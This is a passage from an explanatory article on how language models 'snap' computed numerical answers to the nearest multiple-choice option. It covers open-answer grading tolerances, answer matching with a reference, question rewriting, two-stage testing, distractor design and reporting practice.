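Snapping also makes wrong answers harder to interpret. Teachers use distractors to diagnose errors, which works if each one corresponds to a particular misconception. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset of students' answers, gives the example of 1/2 + 1/3. A student who picks 2/5 has probably added the numerators and the denominators separately. The same inference can fail for a model, which may have computed some other wrong value and picked 2/5 because it was the nearest option.

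Snapping could explain some of the misleading wrong options that Raman and colleagues reported in the 2026 version of their paper, as these mistakes on the pump item show:

| Actual mistake | Computed value | Nearest option | Mistake the option suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the rate as 2.5 | 30 | D, 27 | Applying the rate twice |
| Misplaces the decimal point | 180 | D, 27 | Applying the rate twice |
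| Adds 1.5 to 12 | 13.5 | B, 12 | Ignoring the rate |
| Reads 12 minutes as 2 | 3 | A, 8 | Dividing instead of multiplying |

A misread digit and a misplaced decimal point both make it look as if the model applied the rate twice, although it multiplied only once. Guessing and faulty elimination can also lead a model to choose a distractor that suggests an error it didn't make, so such a choice isn't proof of snapping.

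The audit can measure the problem by counting how many responses that chose a distractor also computed its value. Suppose a model picks D on 40 similar items but computes D's value on only 10. A developer who looked only at the chosen letters might train it on 40 examples of applying a rate once, even though most of its errors came from misreading the numbers.

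## Designing tests that do not reward it

Stating a penalty for wrong letters usually has little effect on models' answers, so a tester who wants to stop rewarding snapping has to change the questions, the options or the grading. For numerical items, the most direct change is to hide the options and ask for the number, so that an answer of 20.4 litres earns no point.

### Choosing a tolerance for open answers

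The tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for rounding but narrower than the error caused by the smallest mistake the tester wants to catch. In the pump item, misreading the rate by 0.1 changes the answer by 1.2 litres, or 6.7%, and misreading the time by a minute changes it by 8.3%. Any tolerance below 6.7% catches both mistakes, and 1% still allows for rounding.

The same 1% tolerance would be too wide for a question about a pump that delivers 15.5 litres a minute. A model that misreads the rate as 15.6 gets 187.2 litres instead of 186, which is only 0.65% too high. The tester can set a narrower tolerance for that item or choose numbers for which a one-digit slip changes the answer by a larger percentage.

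Constants cause a similar problem. A model that uses 10 m/s² for gravity instead of 9.81 gets a weight that is 1.9% too high. A tolerance of 2% would accept that answer, but it would also accept real errors of the same size. Giving the constant's value in the question avoids this problem.

Chandak and colleagues limited the difference between the response and the reference to 1% of their mean. For a reference of 18, this accepts answers from about 17.82 to 18.18. The formula fails when the reference is zero, because any other number counts as 200% off. These items need an absolute limit, such as 0.01 in the units of the answer.

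One of their examples, from MMLU-Pro, asks for the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The reference answer is 0, because the surroundings lose exactly as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma-3-27B considered only the gas. When shown ten options, it computed 2.88 J/K, wrote that the closest option was 3.2 J/K, and submitted that. Without the options, it answered 2.89 J/K. Both answers are wrong, but a developer could identify the mistake only from the open-ended one.

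#### What hiding the options costs

The main drawback is the loss of questions. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough to stand alone and had a single correct answer. That left 126 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and less than half of MMLU-Pro, with a larger share of science and engineering questions and a smaller share of law, history and psychology.

Removing the options also lowers scores, partly because models lose lucky guesses. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) removed the options from GPQA Diamond and had five models vote on whether each answer matched the reference. Average accuracy for the 11 models tested both ways fell from 66% to 51%. Correcting the 66% for guessing lowers it to 55%, so blind guessing could account for 11 of the 15 points. The best score fell from 91% to 77%, and guessing could account for only about three of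 those 14 points.

*From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 2,576 medical questions and found that scores dropped by an average of 31.3 points when the options were removed. The gap between smaller and larger models was also narrower with options than without them. Most medical answers are words, so choosing the option closest to a computed number can explain little of that drop.

Some failures in open-answer mode are unrelated to the question. Several reasoning models in the GPQA test reached their output limit before they answered. The researchers reran those questions with higher limits instead of counting the empty replies as errors.

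### Answer matching

A program can compare 20.4 with 18, but it can't easily tell whether "the heart's lower left chamber" means the same as "left ventricle". Answer matching uses a second model for this comparison. The tested model answers without seeing any options, and the second model receives the question, the reference answer and the response, then checks only whether the response matches the reference. A judge without a reference has to determine on its own whether the response is correct.

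Chandak and colleagues first tried this on competition mathematics, where a rule-based program could supply the true marks. They used Scott's π to measure agreement because raw agreement can mislead. If a model is right 70% of the time, a grader that accepts every answer agrees with the true marks 70% of the time, but its π is below zero.

| Grading method | Agreement with the true marks (π) |
|---|---|
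| DeepSeek-V3 compares the answer with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B compares the answer with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges without the reference | 0.72 |
| Tested model accepts or rejects each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Software picks the option the tested model finds most probable | 0.07 |

A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters did far better than an unaided judge with 671 billion, because comparing two answers is much easier than solving the problem.

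Two of the researchers graded about 800 responses by hand on each of two tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Recent large models that compared responses with a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as the two people agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. Models that judged without a reference agreed less well, and multiple-choice scoring agreed least. When leading models judged without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were accepting wrong answers.

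The researchers added up the cost of running 17 models on both tests and found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, and sometimes less. The models wrote longer replies when they could see options, and the cost of the extra text outweighed the cost of the matcher.

The method removes snapping because the tested model has no list to choose from and the matcher doesn't have to find the closest option. The matcher could still accept a vague or hedged reply. Its prompt allows a response to contain "additional possible correct answers", so it might mark "18 or 20.4 litres" as correct. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether models could exploit this, and they suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score so that a suspiciously high matching score is easier to notice. A tester can also require a single final answer and use a program to compare numbers.

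The choice of grading model also affects measured accuracy. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, switching between two graders changed the measured accuracy of the same set of video answers by up to 11.9 points, even though both graders had the reference answers.

### Rewriting questions by answer type

Liu and colleagues built ReVeL to keep the questions that other conversions discard. It sorts them by the kind of answer they need, and a language model rewrites each group differently.

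| Answer type | What the rewriting does | Who grades it | Share of MMLU-Pro sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | States the units and the answer format | Program | 39.7% |
| Keyword | Lists acceptable synonyms | Program | 19.6% |
| Short open answer | Turns the item into a specific question | Language model | 20.8% |
| Depends on the options | Asks for true or false on each option | Program | 19.9% |

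Across four benchmarks, a program could grade about 70% to 96% of the rewritten items. Using the program for those items and a language model for the rest gave the right grade on 98.5% of 600 sampled responses, compared with 97.3% when a language model graded everything, a difference of about seven responses. The mixed method wrongly accepted fewer answers, but on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, it rejected more correct ones and was slightly less accurate than the language model alone.

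GPT-5's score fell from 84.6% to 67.6% on the rewritten MMLU-Pro items and from 79.2% to 59.5% on MMMU. InternVL3-8B, a smaller open model, dropped from 60.0% to 32.1% on MMMU. Liu and colleagues didn't correct these drops for guessing.

One of their examples shows how much a list of options can give away. The question asks for a refrigerator's coefficient of performance, which is its cooling load divided by the power it uses, and for the power needed to handle a load of 150 kW. The options are 4.07 with 31.8 kW, 4.97 with 33.8 kW, and 4.87 with 30.8 kW. Only the last pair is consistent, since 150 / 30.8 = 4.87. A model could find the correct answer with one division per option, without analysing the refrigerator. The rewritten version asks for the two numbers directly, so there are no options to check.

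But rewriting a question to remove the options doesn't fix errors in the question itself. The printed question puts the evaporator, the cold part of the machine, at 212°C, almost certainly a misprint for −12°C. A model can still pick the reference answer when it sees the options, but it can't reach that answer by taking the rewritten question literally.

Rewriting a question can also add hints. One art question began "Goya created this work while", and the correct answer was that he was a court painter. The rewritten question therefore asked what "professional position" he held, which rules out two of the original wrong options, that he was in exile or studying in Rome.

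The true-or-false items still show the model the options. A model whose answer matches none of them can mark them all false, which ordinary multiple choice doesn't allow. But if it assumes that exactly one is true, it can still mark the option nearest its answer as true.

### Collecting an answer before showing the options

In a two-stage test, the tester first asks the question without options and records the model's answer, then shows the options and asks the model to choose one. Because the tester also gets a letter, they can keep questions whose open answers are hard to grade.

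Raman and colleagues found that, with this order, multiple-choice scores still predicted open-answer scores well. To avoid penalising models that solved a problem but chose the wrong letter, they gave credit for a correct answer at either stage. They also subtracted what each model could gain from the options alone. All but one of the models in this comparison still scored higher when they saw the options from the start, so the two-stage design removed an advantage.

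The two-stage design failed for models that always reason before answering. These models could reason again once the options appeared, and when they got credit for a correct answer at either stage, they scored higher than on the ordinary test. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and treat the design mainly as a measure for non-reasoning models. When "none of the above" replaced the correct option in some second-stage lists, reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower than on the ordinary test.

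Even a model that can't reason again can snap in the second stage. If it has recorded 20.4 litres and must now choose from 8, 12, 18 and 27, it has little choice but to submit C, the closest option. The second stage therefore needs a "no match" choice, which earns no point when the correct answer is on the list. If the model still picks C, the tester can compare it with the recorded 20.4 and count a snap. For numbers, a program can replace the model in the second stage and compare the recorded value with each option.

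A video experiment suggests how much scores depend on whether "no match" is an allowed answer. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* had three AI agents search videos without seeing the options, then showed them the options at the last step and made them choose one. Accuracy stayed within 3.4 points of the ordinary multiple-choice score in all 18 pairings of agent and benchmark. The researchers also gave each agent's open answer to a separate model, which either matched it to an option or replied that none fitted. Scores were lower with this method in 17 of the 18 pairings. For one agent on long videos, accuracy was 82.3% with the options shown throughout, 79.2% with the options shown at the end, and 67.8% with the matching model, which found no match for 10% of the answers.

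Forced matching explains only part of that difference, because the agent still had everything it had seen in the video when it made its final choice, while the matcher had only the written answer. But hiding the options during the search clearly did little by itself to lower the scores.

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tried two-stage testing on four small models with 1,140 MMLU questions. In one version, the model matched its own open answer to an option. In the other, software chose the option with the most similar text.

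| Model | Ordinary multiple choice | Two stages, matched by the model | Two stages, matched by text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 81.6% | 46.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 83.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 68.5% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 59.4% | 37.4% |

Having the model match answers to options took two requests per question instead of one and changed most scores little. Matching by text similarity needed only one request but lowered scores sharply. For GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy fell by 35 points. The software returned no option for 155 questions, or 14% of the total, so most of the loss must have come from answers that it matched to the wrong option.

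### Designing better options

A tester who has to show options can at least make snapping less rewarding by including the results of common mistakes and spacing the options more closely than the model's likely errors. Suppose the pump item's options become 17, 18, 20.4 and 22 litres. The correct answer is still 18, but a model that computes 20.4, which used to earn a point by snapping, now finds its wrong answer among the options.

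| Mistake | Computed value | Nearest of 8, 12, 18, 27 | Nearest of 17, 18, 20.4, 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the rate as 1.7 | 20.4 | 18, earns the point | 20.4, no point |
| Reads the rate as 1.4 | 16.8 | 18, earns the point | 17, no point |
| Reads 12 minutes as 13 | 19.5 | 18, earns the point | 20.4, no point |
| Reads the rate as 1.6 | 19.2 | 18, earns the point | Tie between 18 and 20.4 |
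| Makes a small slip at the end | 18.6 | 18, earns the point | 18, earns the point |
| Divides instead of multiplying | 8 | 8, no point | 17, no point |

The range of answers that earn the point shrinks from 15–22.5 litres to 17.5–19.2 litres. The fact that the pump must deliver more than 12 litres also doesn't rule out any option.

The new list has drawbacks. A model that divides now picks 17, so the tester learns nothing about the mistake from its answer. The tolerance for a match must stay below half a litre, half the gap between 17 and 18. 20.4 is also the only option with a decimal, so a model might choose or avoid it because of its format. Writing the others as 17.0, 18.0 and 22.0 fixes that.

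Close spacing doesn't help if the key is the highest or lowest option, because it is then the nearest option to every answer beyond it. Always keeping the key away from both ends would let a model that learned this pattern discard the highest and lowest options and be right half the time by guessing between the other two.

The best distractors are probably mistakes that models actually make. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*, collected wrong answers from 60 open models on GSM8K and used them as options. The resulting multiple-choice scores had an average correlation of 0.859 with the models' open-answer scores, compared with 0.705 when the distractors were random numbers, usually within 50% of the correct answer. The models answered with a letter and no written calculation, so this doesn't measure snapping, but it suggests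 that being close to the correct answer isn't enough to make a good distractor. Newer models make different mistakes, so a tester would need to update the list.

#### Longer and harder lists

MMLU-Pro's longer option lists were meant to make it harder than MMLU. But none of the entropy question's ten options is near 2.88 J/K, the value a model gets if it leaves out the surroundings. The option marked correct was also the only one without a unit.

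Raman and colleagues compared MMLU and MMLU-Pro by showing models the options without the question. They corrected the scores for chance, so a model that answered 19% of ten-option questions correctly would score 0.10. MMLU-Pro was harder for most models to exploit, though two Mistral models scored higher on it than on MMLU. Non-reasoning models still typically scored between 0.05 and 0.10 on MMLU-Pro, and reasoning models scored higher on it than non-reasoning models did on MMLU.

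Chandak and colleagues found a stronger effect when they trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%. They suspect that wrong options written by a language model, as many of MMLU-Pro's were, are easier to tell apart from the correct one. Raman and colleagues conclude in the 2026 version of their paper that harder wrong options don't reliably stop models from exploiting the list of options.

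Those experiments measured answering from the options alone, not snapping, because a model that can't see the question can't compute an answer. More options could reduce snapping on numerical items if some fall close to the key, but these results can't show whether MMLU-Pro's do.

### The case for keeping multiple choice

Multiple-choice tests are quick to grade, and two testers who apply the same rule to the same letters get the same score. Zhang and colleagues needed seven hours to run Qwen1.5-32B on the open version of GSM8K and 13 minutes to run it on the multiple-choice version on the same machine. Many of the models they tested also gave open replies from which the software couldn't extract an answer, for instance because the model repeated itself or wrote a program instead. The software could always extract a letter on the multiple-choice version.

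Zhang and colleagues' multiple-choice scores correlated with the open scores at 0.80 to 0.88, depending on the number of options. That was good evidence for the format in 2024, but the models ranged from 60 million to 72 billion parameters, and a test can separate models that far apart and still put two similar ones in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues also saved time by reading the letter directly from each model's output probabilities. That saving doesn't carry over to reasoning models, which write out their working in either format. A method that always extracts a letter also can't show when the model's own answer was missing from the list.

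*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* offers more recent support. Accuracy on its paired news questions was 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without, but the chatbots ranked the same both ways. Options raised the weaker models' scores more, with gaps ranging from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers kept multiple choice for their main results because they could score it more precisely, and they treat those scores as an upper bound on accuracy.

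Some questions also can't be answered without their options. In Hanna and Feng's MMLU sample, 78 of the 1,140 questions had an option such as "all of the above", which means nothing without the other options. Other questions ask which of several statements is best supported, and a reasonable answer written without seeing those statements might not resemble any of them.

Balepur and colleagues argue that multiple choice should nevertheless stop being the standard format. It tests whether a model can recognise a good answer, but models that can do this don't always produce one. The format also works poorly for questions with several defensible answers. They cite a study of common-sense questions in which people rated a supposedly wrong option as the most plausible more than 20% of the time.

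One recommendation is to use short open answers, or multiple choice with a written explanation that the tester also grades. On the pump item, a model that submitted C and explained that 1.7 × 12 = 20.4 would earn the point for its letter but not for its explanation. However, someone has to grade the explanation, and a model can write a convincing one that doesn't reflect how it chose its answer.

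Balepur and colleagues would keep multiple choice for reading comprehension, for checking objective facts and for tasks that involve comparing answers. They also point out that when people or models judge free conversations, the results are hard to reproduce and easy to game.

Their position is compatible with the practical defence of multiple choice for most questions, but that defence is weakest for calculations. The pump question makes sense without its options, and a program can check a number almost as easily as a letter. A tester who keeps the options on such a question saves little work and makes snapping possible. Questions that need their options seldom ask for a computed value, so the format does less harm there.

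### What to disclose

A test report should give enough detail for a reader to see how far the options and the grading rules affected the score. For 1,000 numerical items, the main entries might look like this, with invented figures:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with options | 76% |
| Accuracy without options, same items | 61% |
| Tolerance | 1%, or 0.01 units if the reference is zero |
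| Unmatched rate with options | 170 of the 950 replies with a readable value |
| Unmatched answers that earned the point | 80 |
| Fallback rule | A reply with no letter counts as wrong (12 replies) |

The two accuracies have to cover the same questions, so the tester should also state how many the conversion removed. If a language model did the matching, the report should give its name and version. Hanna and Feng recommend accounting for outputs that the software couldn't score, because a method can look accurate on the replies it parses while failing to parse many others.

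In this example, the options raised the score by 15 points, and unmatched answers that earned credit could account for eight of those points. The other seven could come from guessing, working backwards from the options, successful second attempts or rationalised snapping, which an unmatched rate doesn't capture.
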